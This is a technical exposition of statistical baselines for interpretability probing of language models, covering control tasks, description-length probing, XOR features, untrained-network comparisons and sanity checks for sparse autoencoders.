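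Suppose a researcher flips a coin to assign each of 1,000 prompts to one of two groups, then trains a linear probe to predict the group from the model's representation of the prompt, a vector of 4,096 numbers. The probe gives a prompt with representation $h$ the score $w \cdot h + b$ and picks the group from the sign of the score. It classifies every training prompt correctly if it gives +1 to each prompt in one group and −1 to each prompt in the other. These conditions are 1,000 linear equations in 4,097 unknowns, the 4,096 weights in $w$ and the constant $b$. Unless some of the equations contradict each other, they have a solution, so the probe can fit the coin flips perfectly.

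The equations can't contradict each other if the points are in general position, which means that they don't line up more than they have to (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on). In $d$ dimensions, a linear probe with a constant can therefore fit every labelling of up to $d+1$ such points. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 what happens with more. Of the $2^m$ ways to label $m$ points with two labels, the number that a linear probe can fit is

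$$C(m,d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{m-1}{i}.$$

*Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves that no arrangement of the points allows more labellings than the formula gives. In a plane ($d=2$), the formula gives all 8 labellings of three points but only 14 of the 16 labellings of four points. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two impossible labellings are those that put opposite corners in the same group.

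Dividing the count by $2^m$ gives the share of labellings that the probe can fit, which equals the probability that $m-1$ fair coin flips produce at most $d$ heads. With 4,096 dimensions, the share is 1 for up to 4,097 prompts, exactly one half for 8,194 prompts, and less than 1 in $10^{70}$ for 10,000 prompts. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) derives that the share is also one half for probes without a constant when there are twice as many points as weights.

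A probe can fit fewer labellings when the points aren't in general position (*Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks*, 2026), and researchers often reduce the number further by penalising large weights. But many of the studies described so far trained their probes on fewer than 4,097 prompts, so perfect training accuracy would be no evidence that the model encodes the grouping.

Randomly shuffling the labels should reduce a probe's held-out accuracy to about chance, because a test prompt's label then has nothing to do with its activations. With four equally common labels, the probe will be right about a quarter of the time, whatever rule it learned in training. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 language models sorted inputs into three classes with accuracies between 0.69 and 0.91. With shuffled labels, their average accuracy was 0.332, close to chance.

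The paper takes the drop as a sign that its probes weren't just separating arbitrary classes. But even a probe that could fit any training set would score about a third on new items with shuffled labels, so the drop isn't evidence about how much the probe can memorise.

A more direct way to limit what a probe can fit is to give it fewer numbers. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compresses each representation to 64 random combinations of its numbers and trains the probe again. By Cover's count, a linear probe on 64 numbers can fit every labelling of at most 65 points, and half the labellings of 130. If accuracy survives the compression, the probe didn't need thousands of adjustable weights. The paper rightly calls this a comparison with a compressed representation, not a chance baseline, because the 64 combinations still contain much of the original information.

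### Building a control task

Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal whether a probe has memorised labels when the same items occur in both the training and test data. For example, a probe that predicts grammatical categories may be tested on new sentences, but it can repeat the labels from training for most of their words because it has seen those words before. Shuffling labels separately for each occurrence of a word doesn't reveal this memorisation either, because it leaves the probe no consistent labels to memorise.

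Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a random labelling that a probe can memorise. They used newspaper text with 45 grammatical tags and representations from ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks. The procedure is:

1. List every word type, meaning every distinct word in the text.
2. Draw a random tag for each word type, with common tags more likely than rare ones, in the same proportions as in the real data.
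3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever its context, in both the training and test data.
4. Train the same kind of probe, with the same settings, on the random tags.
5. Subtract its test accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

In the control task, "love" might always be tagged as a preposition and "mortgage" always as an adverb. The tags don't reflect grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising the tag for each word. The highest possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus whatever the probe gets right by guessing on the rest.

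Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small networks that pass the representation through one or more hidden layers before choosing a tag. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a linear probe and of MLPs with one hidden layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
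| The same MLP with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large MLP are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the MLP is 21.6 percentage points more accurate on the random tags. The MLP's high accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo's representations are organised by grammatical category, since it predicts the random tags nearly as well.

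The linear probe's 71.2% is also surprisingly high. The control task gives every occurrence of a word type the same arbitrary tag, and those occurrences have similar activations, which makes the tags easier to fit. By Cover's count, the probe could not fit a separate random tag for every occurrence, because ELMo's representations have 1,024 numbers and the training text has about 950,000 words.

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was the most popular way to stop probes from memorising, but it made the MLP slightly less selective. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. In a harder task, where the probe had to find the word that each word grammatically depends on, an MLP with default settings scored higher on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

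Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy also reversed their order. Several earlier studies had found that probes identified grammatical categories slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words, which would help a probe whether or not the layer represents grammar better.

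Selectivity shows how well the probe could have memorised the labels, not how much it did. A probe trained on the real tags may not use the shortcut that it had to use on the random ones, so a selectivity of 26 doesn't mean that 26 points of accuracy came from the model and 71 from memorising.

### Objections to penalising memorisation

Pimentel and colleagues reject the idea behind selectivity in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. For them, the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between the labels $T$ and the representation $R$,

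$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about a label in bits and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. The average log loss of a probe can't fall below $H(T \mid R)$, apart from sampling error. A probe therefore underestimates the information, and the best-performing probe underestimates it least. On this view, researchers should use the most powerful probe they can train, which contradicts Hewitt and Liang's advice.

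Under this definition, Pimentel and colleagues prove that if no two sentences get exactly the same vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do. A perfect probe would then measure a fact about English and give us no information about the model.

In place of control tasks, they propose control functions. A control function $c$ leaves the labels alone and replaces each representation with a poorer version of it, such as a static word vector. The gain is the information that this replacement loses:

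$$\text{gain} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)).$$

This is a text-only baseline measured in bits when the replacement is static word vectors. Pimentel and colleagues tested BERT in eleven languages. For grammatical categories, BERT's representations gave a positive gain over static vectors in only five of them. In English the gain was 0.16 bits out of 3.61. For the grammatical relation between two words, which depends more on context, the gain was positive in all eleven languages but never more than about 12% of the total.

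The gain for Turkish grammatical categories was −0.13 bits. A true gain can't be negative, because discarding context can't add information. The estimate was negative because the probes had limited training data and learned more easily from the static vectors. So even this approach, which is meant to measure how much information exists, partly measures how easily a probe can extract it. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and ask for a proper definition of ease of extraction.

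They also object to the control task. A look-up table with no trained weights would solve it by returning the tag that the word had in training, or the most common tag for a new word. Maximising selectivity therefore means choosing a probe that is bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

The look-up table objection is weaker against the control task than against using selectivity to choose a probe. Hewitt and Liang designed the task so that a probe could solve it only by memorising, so its score measures how good a look-up table the probe can become. One of their examples shows how hard it is to choose a probe. Their MLP probes often mislabelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, and their linear probes did so less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined separate clues, a plural ending and a capitalised name,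 into a category that the model doesn't use. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the mistake is a reason to look for a more accurate probe. Accuracy scores can't settle this dispute, because it is about whether combining clues counts as reading the representation.

### Measuring effort with description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how easily labels can be extracted from representations. A sender has the representations and their labels, a receiver has only the representations, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. A label to which a shared probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send, so better predictions shorten the message. But the receiver also needs the probe, and a more complicated probe takes more bits to send.

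The simpler of their two methods, online coding, avoids sending the probe at all. The sender transmits the first block of labels without any probe. Both sides train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next block, then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end. For $K$ possible labels and $S$ blocks, the first of which holds $n_1$ items, the total cost is

$$L = n_1\log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S}\,\sum_{i \in B_j}\log_2\frac{1}{q_j(y_i \mid x_i)},$$

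where $B_j$ is the $j$-th block, $q_j$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before it, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the representation and label of item $i$.

Without a probe, sending the labels for 200 prompts from the four types of advice-seeker takes 2 bits each, or 400 bits. Suppose instead that the sender splits the labels into blocks of 50, 50 and 100, and retrains a probe after each block. The first block takes 100 bits. If the probe trained on it gives each correct label in the second block a probability of 0.5, that block takes 50 bits. If the retrained probe gives 0.8, the last block takes 32 bits, for a total of 182. A probe that needed all 200 prompts before it predicted anything would leave the total at 400 bits, even if it then reached the same final accuracy.

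Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's data, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Layer 0 is ELMo's input layer, which does not use context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

Encoding the tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits. On layers 1 and 2, the probe's accuracy is only 6 to 8 points higher on the real tags than on the random ones, but the random tags take five to six times as many bits. The second method, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gave similar totals. It also removed units that the probe didn't need. On layer 1, this left 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260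 for the random ones.

Voita and Titov consider accuracy simply wrong on layer 0, where probes scored higher on the random tags than on the real ones, and they report the same reversal in 8 of 10 probe settings. That seems a little harsh, because accuracy correctly reflects how well the layer 0 vectors determine each kind of tag. At layer 0, a word has the same vector in every sentence, which completely determines its random tag but not its real one, since "love" can be a noun or a verb. Description length also shows that a probe needs much more data to learn the random tags.

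Description length and selectivity can rank layers differently, so one can't replace the other. The real tags take fewer bits on layer 1 than on layer 2, so layer 1 represents grammar better by that measure, but Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is higher on layer 2. Description length measures how easily a probe learns the categories, while selectivity measures how far the probe outperforms what it could have memorised. A claim that one layer "encodes the grouping better" is ambiguous unless the measure is specified.

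### The representation also affects the control score

Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as ones that only the probe can learn, which suggests that the control score depends only on the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this on GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. Their MLP probe scored 69.6% on random tags when it used the trained model's representations, but only 45.7% when it used those of a copy with random weights. For a linear probe, the score fell from 48.8% to 35.8%.

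The control score therefore depends on how easily the representation lets a probe recognise words. Hewitt and Liang had already found that ELMo's layers differ in this way. But the result undermines comparisons of selectivity between models, because a model can get a lower selectivity just by representing words more distinctly. It also produced a contradiction in Li and colleagues' own study. Their new method, which trains a short prefix to make the model itself name the label, had the lowest selectivity of three methods on the trained model. Judged by how little it could learn from the random one, it was the best. (They trained every probe for a single pass over the data, so some of these gaps could reflect speed of learning.)

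### What current practice keeps

Most of this argument took place between 2019 and 2022 and was about grammatical categories in models that are small and old by current standards, but its practical advice has lasted. The standards Barez and colleagues recommend in their 2026 survey include reporting a control-task baseline, using the simplest probe that works, and checking that results hold across random seeds and data splits. They also suggest using description length to weigh accuracy against complexity.

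Definitions of a control task often omit an important requirement, that recurring items keep the same label. Barez and colleagues, for example, define it only as a task that assigns random labels to inputs. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) follows this looser usage and gives each of 191 multiple-choice questions about images its own random answer from A to D. If each question occurs only once, a probe cannot apply labels it memorized in training to the test set, so the control is a shuffled-label control.

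The random answers in that study were also spread evenly across the options, while the real ones weren't. A was correct for 71 questions and D for only 23. A probe that ignored the activations and always chose A would score 37% on the real answers and about 25% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 12 points. The paper's main probes exceeded 25 points, so they probably did find something in the activations. But drawing the random answers in the same proportions as the real ones, as Hewitt and Liang did, would have removed the 12-point advantage of always choosing A.

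Other recent studies keep the original logic but change the recurring item. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to tell which hidden states from a model's written reasoning lead to success on a task. Success rates differ along the text, so a probe could score well only from working out a state's position. One control measures how well the probe can exploit position by giving all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link with individual questions. All 50 main probes beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

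*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a similar idea for models that track a changing state through a sequence, such as whether the number of 1s so far is odd. It moves each sequence's whole series of labels to another sequence, which preserves any pattern tied to position. Probes trained on the moved labels scored no better than a guess based on position, while probes trained on the real labels scored between 94% and 100%.

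*Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model saw a benchmark during training, requires two controls. These are a task with random labels and the strongest classifier the researcher can build from surface differences between the two sets of items. The classifier is usually harder to beat for groupings that people propose.

### Control tasks for whole prompts

A grouping of prompts assigns one label to each whole prompt rather than to each word. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a control task for grammatical categories in six languages. They concluded that control tasks don't apply to whole sentences, so they compared their news-topic probes with an untrained network instead.

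Their conclusion holds for labels assigned to word types. But memorising needs only something that recurs on both sides of the split, and in sets of prompts that could be a template, a name or a topic. Suppose a researcher wrote 20 templates and filled each in ten ways to get 200 prompts from advice-seekers. A control task would work as follows:

1. Choose the item that recurs, here the template.
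2. Give each template one of the four types at random, keeping the types as common as they really are.
3. Label every prompt with its template's random type, and keep the original division into training and test prompts.
4. Train the same probe with the same settings, including any search over layers.
5. Repeat with many random assignments and report the average accuracy next to the accuracy on the real types.

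The researcher should also compute what a look-up table would score on the real types by giving each test prompt the most common type among training prompts from its template. This turns Pimentel and colleagues' objection into a baseline. Suppose the probe gets 80% on the real types and 90% on the random ones, for a selectivity of −10. If every template produces a mixture of types and the look-up table gets only 60%, memorising templates can't explain the probe's 80%, however well the probe memorises them and despite its poor selectivity.

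If each template produces only one type, the look-up table gets 100% and the 80% is uninformative, so the researcher has to keep whole templates out of training. A probe can't memorise a template it wasn't trained on, so its accuracy on the random types will fall to about 25%, and any accuracy above that on the real types must come from something that different templates of the same type share. Splitting by template is the better design whenever there are enough templates. Names and topics may still appear in both the training and test sets, but each can have its own control task.

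### Probes can read XORs of arbitrary features

A grouping can be decodable even when the model has no apparent reason to represent it. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024) provides the clearest evidence. The XOR of two yes-or-no features is true when exactly one of them is true. If a model stores the two features only along two separate directions, their four combinations form the corners of a square, and XOR gives opposite corners the same label. A linear probe can't separate the labels unless the activations also have a further direction that depends on the combination of the features.

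Marks doubted that models contain the XORs needed to explain the "Banana" and "Shed" results of Farquhar and colleagues. Rohin Shah, who worked on those experiments, thought that models often do, and Marks set out to prove him wrong.

Marks took true and false statements about where cities are, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", along with their negations, and put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest. Linear probes were trained on Llama-2-13B's layer 14 activations at the final full stop. One label was the XOR of "Alice" and "not", meaning whether exactly one of them appeared, which no plausible task would require the model to compute. The probes predicted it with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on held-out statements. They did the same for every other XOR that Marks tried, including whether exactly one of "true" and "banana" appeared after unrelated text.

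Each statement starts with "Alice" or "Bob" and either contains "not" or doesn't, so the statements have only four forms. The XOR therefore assigns labels arbitrarily to recurring templates, which effectively makes it a control task. A linear probe, the kind Hewitt and Liang found most selective, solved it almost perfectly.

Marks then reran the analysis after shuffling the weights within each of the model's parameter arrays. This destroys the structure learned in training but keeps the overall statistics of the weights. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but they did no better than 75% on the XOR. A probe can reach 75% by predicting the OR of "Alice" and "not", which matches the XOR on three of the four forms. The XOR direction therefore depends on training, and the geometry of large vectors isn't enough to explain it.

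Why training would produce it is unclear. Marks and the people who commented on the post proposed several explanations:

- **Many weak signals.** The model may compute other features that each correlate slightly with the combination, and the probe adds them up. Marks gave this the most weight, while finding it a bit surprising that it could yield such high accuracy.
- **Interference.** The model may compute one feature slightly differently when the other is present, for example because both draw on the same attention heads. Any consistent difference is enough for a probe.
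- **Usefulness.** Early layers may compute many combinations because they can't yet tell which ones later layers will need. Combinations with "not" could be especially useful.
- **Redundancy.** In one commenter's simulation, small random networks produced a readable XOR only if the input contained many copies of each feature.

The finding may also be less general than the post's title suggests. Another commenter tested the XOR of "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews on a different model. Probes scored over 90% on each feature but at most 75% on the XOR, which a probe can reach using the two features alone. The commenter had low confidence in this result and said the setting wasn't exactly comparable.

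XOR directions also threaten a probe's ability to generalise. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for a feature $a$ on data where another feature $b$ is always false. In those data, $a$ and the XOR of $a$ and $b$ are identical, so the probe uses both. Write true as +1 and false as −1, and let $s_a$ and $s_x$ be how strongly the activations vary along the two directions, assumed perpendicular. In the simplest case without noise, the probe with the widest margin weights the directions in proportion to $s_a$ and $s_x$. When $b$ becomes true, the XOR flips to the opposite of $a$, and the score becomes

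$$s_a \cdot s_a a + s_x \cdot s_x(-a) = (s_a^2 - s_x^2)\,a.$$

If both directions are equally strong, the score is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If $a$ is twice as strong, the score keeps the right sign and 60% of its original size. The second case seems more realistic. In Marks's data, "not" and "Alice" dominated the first and third main directions of variation, and their XOR became visible only from the sixth. A probe for truth trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, but one trained on plain statements did much worse on negated ones.

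*Compressed Computation* (2025) found that a probe could read both a basic feature and an XOR from a toy network, but reading the XOR took weights about 2.4 times as large overall. A penalty on large weights would therefore tend to favor the basic feature, which is another reason to use such a penalty.

When the labels in a proposed grouping follow from a few recurring features of the text, a researcher can compare it with other groupings built from the same features. Suppose the labels depend on three yes-or-no features of a prompt, such as whether the writer mentions another person, asks a direct question and gives a deadline. These features make eight combinations, which can be divided into two equal halves in 35 ways. The researcher can run the same probe on all 35. If it decodes most of them about as well as the proposed grouping, the grouping is decodable only in the sense that nearly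 any rule built from those features would be. If the proposed grouping scores highest, the p-value is 1/35, or about 0.03, provided that the combinations are equally common and exchangeable.

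## Repeating the analysis on an untrained network

A probe may decode a grouping from a trained model only because the words of each prompt are still readable in the activations. To find out whether training contributed anything, a researcher can run the same prompts through an untrained network with the same architecture, fit the same probe and compare the two scores. Marks ran a test of this kind on a model with shuffled weights, and found that probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" but couldn't detect their XOR.

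This comparison predates today's chat models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2018 study of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drove a prediction. The maps could still look plausible after the researchers randomised the model's weights. The paper also cites two papers on language, from 2018 and 2019, in which probes on randomised networks were surprisingly accurate.

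### Why a random network can look structured

A network with entirely random weights still gives each token in its vocabulary a fixed vector. Two random vectors with 768 dimensions, the size BERT uses, have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.04. The token vectors are therefore almost perpendicular, and a probe can easily tell the tokens apart.

Averaging the vectors over a prompt preserves much of this. Let $E_v$ be the random vector for token $v$, and let $c_v$ be the number of times the token occurs in a prompt of $n$ tokens. A linear probe with weights $w$ gives the averaged vector the score

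$$w \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_v c_v E_v = \sum_v \frac{c_v}{n}\,(w \cdot E_v).$$

The right-hand side is a word-count classifier in which token $v$ has the weight $w \cdot E_v$. A probe on an untrained network's averaged embeddings is therefore close to a text-only baseline, although 768 numbers are too few to set the weight of every token in a large vocabulary independently. The random layers add updates to these vectors and mix in information from nearby tokens, but the starting vectors stay in the sum.

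Word frequency also affects the average. Common words such as "the" contribute most to it, so chatty and terse prompts have different averages.

An untrained network's activations also carry information about position. BERT adds a separate vector for each position in the text, so the average depends on how long the text is. Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI, handles position differently, but each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. With random weights, it draws on them fairly evenly, and the average of $t$ unrelated vectors shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$. The average vector over 100 tokens is about a fifth as long as the one over four, which gives a probe a clue to the token's position.

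Texts in different proposed groups usually differ in vocabulary, style and length, so an untrained network can often separate them. But a fully random network doesn't place words closer together when their meanings are similar. For example, its vectors for "mortgage" and "rent" are no closer together than those for "mortgage" and "grief".

### Choosing what to randomise

Researchers can randomise different parts of a network, and each choice tests a different claim. The table lists the main variants *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends. A block is one layer of the transformer, and the embeddings are the vectors the network starts from.

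| Comparison network | What it keeps | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Word identity, position and the architecture | Did training add anything? |
| Blocks random, trained embeddings kept | Also which words occur in similar contexts | Did the layers add anything to the word vectors? |
| One block random | The rest of the trained network | Does the result depend on this block? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Whatever the model had learned by then | When did the structure appear? |
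| Random rotation of the activations | All distances and angles between inputs | Does the result depend on individual neurons? |

Rotation is useless as a baseline for an ordinary linear probe. If a rotation $R$ turns every representation $h$ into $Rh$, a probe with weights $Rw$ gives the same scores as the original probe with weights $w$. The usual penalty on large weights is also the same, because $Rw$ and $w$ have the same length. Rotation is the right comparison for a claim that a particular neuron responds to people who want comfort.

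The test itself works like a shuffle test, except that the labels stay fixed and the network changes:

1. Choose which weights to randomise.
2. Run the same inputs through $B$ randomised networks, and repeat the whole analysis on each one, including any tuning and any search for the best layer.
3. Compute the permutation p-value as usual, counting the random networks that score at least as high as the trained one.
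4. Report the gap between the trained model's score and the average random score, as well as the p-value.

Step 4 matters because random networks often score within a narrow range, so even a tiny gain from training can be highly significant. The test takes little compute because the random networks don't need training. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05 if the researcher tests a single layer or keeps only the best layer from each network, as in the max-statistic procedure.

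### Sentiment, grammar and places

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied this test to three standard probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each.

The sentiment experiment used 1,000 sentences from film reviews and a 12-layer version of BERT. At each layer, a linear probe predicted positive or negative sentiment from the activations averaged over each sentence, and was scored by 10-fold cross-validation. The probes clearly beat guessing at every layer, but the test couldn't distinguish them from probes on the fully randomised copies.

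Training may still have taught BERT something about sentiment. The trained model's advantage over the random copies rose clearly in the later layers, which suggests that a larger sample might confirm a real difference. With 1,000 sentences, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a gain of a point or two would be easy to miss. A probe that could use word order, instead of an average over the sentence, might also show a bigger gain.

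The second experiment trained one probe per layer to classify individual tokens from 500 sentences by grammatical category, such as noun or verb. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found, and only those layers beat the randomised copies. Even there, the advantage over the randomised copies was much smaller than the advantage over always guessing the most common category.

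Most English words nearly always belong to the same category, so a probe that recognises individual words can do well even on an untrained network. Context helps mainly with ambiguous words, and this benefit may appear in a trained model's middle layers.

The third experiment tested a more ambitious claim. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations on their names. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeated one of their experiments on Pythia-160m, a small model with 160 million parameters. This time it kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the blocks. These were the approximate shares of variance in the coordinates that the probes explained:

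- trained embeddings, before the first block: 0.45
- last layer, after random blocks: 0.38

The embeddings alone beat guessing by about 100 standard deviations. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones in the early layers, and the gap grew to about 25 standard deviations by the final layers. The paper concludes that the model learns to encode space beyond the geometry already in its embeddings.

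To show that the blocks added something about space, the trained layers also have to beat 0.45, the score of the embeddings alone. Random blocks damage the information in the embeddings, which lowers the score to 0.38, so a network whose blocks did nothing would keep the score at 0.45 and easily beat the random baseline. The gap of 25 standard deviations doesn't show this either, because the spread among random networks can be very small.

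### What remains of the claim about space

As Gurnee and Tegmark found, linear probes can predict the locations of places from a language model's activations far better than guessing. But the experiment on Pythia-160m weakens the inference that the network's layers must have worked out a map, because a good part of it is available before the first layer runs.

Pythia's embeddings are learned during training, and they probably contain geographic information because the names of nearby places occur in similar texts. A baseline that keeps the trained embeddings therefore can't test whether training put the information there. To test that, the researcher would have to randomise the embeddings too. Even a fully random network would probably score above zero, because place names in the same region share pieces such as "San" or "-ville".

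The result for such a small model may also be weak evidence about larger ones. In Barenholtz's comparison, probes on Llama-2-7B explained roughly 30 percentage points more of the variance in coordinates than static word vectors did. Probing that model's bare embeddings, and the model with random blocks, would show how much of the gap comes from its layers. None of these results bears on whether a model uses the coordinates when it answers a geography question.

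### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Probes test a grouping that the researcher supplies. Researchers also use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find features in the activations without labels, and then look for one that matches a concept they care about, such as requests for comfort. An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list $z$ that is nearly all zeros, and the decoder uses the list to rebuild the original vector:

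$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. Each entry of $z$ is one feature's activity, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction.

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers often evaluate them automatically. A language model reads the texts in which a feature is most active and writes a description. It then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active. If the predictions are accurate, the feature counts as interpretable.

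Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores depend on the language model having learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 100 million tokens of web text. For each size, they compared the trained model with four others:

- the model's actual starting weights, before any training
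- random weights with the same average and variance as the trained ones, including the embeddings
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- a control that uses the trained weights but replaces every token's embedding with fresh random noise, so that even the same word gets a different vector each time

For each SAE, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe them and make the predictions. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The usual measures of how well an SAE rebuilds the activations were also broadly similar for both kinds of network. Random networks scored relatively low for the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as size increased.

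A random network that gave each token a consistent vector did nearly as well as a trained one. The control kept all the trained weights but removed this consistency, and its features became almost uninterpretable. So a high interpretability score can come from consistent token vectors without training, but not from trained weights alone.

For example, one feature from layer 28 of the largest model, after many random blocks, fired on the token "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov". The describing model labeled it "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts", which misses the pattern. Other features from random networks responded to "small", "tasks" or "papers".

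The scale of the random weights also mattered. Networks whose random weights matched the average and variance of the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than networks with the actual starting weights did. Two "untrained baselines" may therefore differ in strength.

Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why an SAE finds features in a random network. The first is that the network may preserve sparsity already present in its input. If the input is a sparse combination of features, $x = Dz$, where $D$ holds the feature directions and most entries of $z$ are zero, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. The directions change, but $z$ is as sparse as before, and an SAE can still find it. The second is that random networks may make their inputs sparser. When Heap and colleagues passed static word vectors through a small random network, SAEs needed less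 activity to reconstruct the outputs as well as they reconstructed the inputs. They leave open which explanation matters more in a full transformer.

### Where trained and random networks differed

The average scores hid a clear difference in what the features respond to. For each feature, Heap and colleagues took its most active examples and computed the share $q_v$ of its total activity that fell on each token $v$. The entropy of these shares,

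$$H = -\sum_v q_v \log q_v,$$

is zero for a feature that responds to a single token and higher for one that responds to many. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In random networks it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way.

In random networks, the more tokens a feature responded to, the worse its description tended to predict its activity. Trained models also had features that responded to many different tokens but were still easy to describe. A researcher would need features like these for a grouping such as "requests for comfort", which no single word defines.

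SAE researchers had made much the same point in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion of an earlier version of the paper. One commenter argued that random networks score well because they still yield single-token features, which are the easiest kind to describe automatically. Another blamed the evaluation methods and offered to bet that features from random networks would be much worse. The entropy results support both arguments.

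A commenter also pointed out that researchers at Anthropic had trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with random weights in 2023. They found many single-token features, such as one for "nature", and others that responded to seemingly arbitrary bits of LaTeX or code, which they couldn't interpret. They concluded that training had created richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would. In that small model, automated scores did separate trained from random weights, which fits Heap and colleagues' finding that the gap was wider for small models.

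The choice of data also matters. Heap and colleagues mention a 2024 study that used SAEs on chess models and found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. In language, a rare word often corresponds to a specific meaning, so a feature for that word looks meaningful by itself. In chess, no single token corresponds to a concept like a fork, where one piece attacks two others.

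Heap and colleagues' result means that when an SAE feature matches a proposed grouping, a good automated score isn't evidence that training produced the feature. A researcher should also check that the feature responds to varied wording and that SAEs trained on random networks don't contain an equally good match. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random networks.

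### Randomising the autoencoder instead

A high SAE score could also fail to reflect what the SAE has learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomised parts of the SAE. They compared normal SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The feature directions stay at random values, while the encoder learns.
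- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- **Frozen encoder.** The directions that determine which inputs activate each feature stay random, while the activation threshold and the decoder learn.

The restricted versions' main scores were close to those of normal SAEs: 0.87 versus 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 versus 0.72 for causal editing. Sparse probing measures how accurately a classifier can detect a concept, such as a profession, from the single SAE feature most associated with it. Causal editing swaps feature values between inputs, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language people speak there.

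However, the headline scores come from different restricted versions. The table shows results for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three random seeds.

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one feature | Sparse probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
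| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

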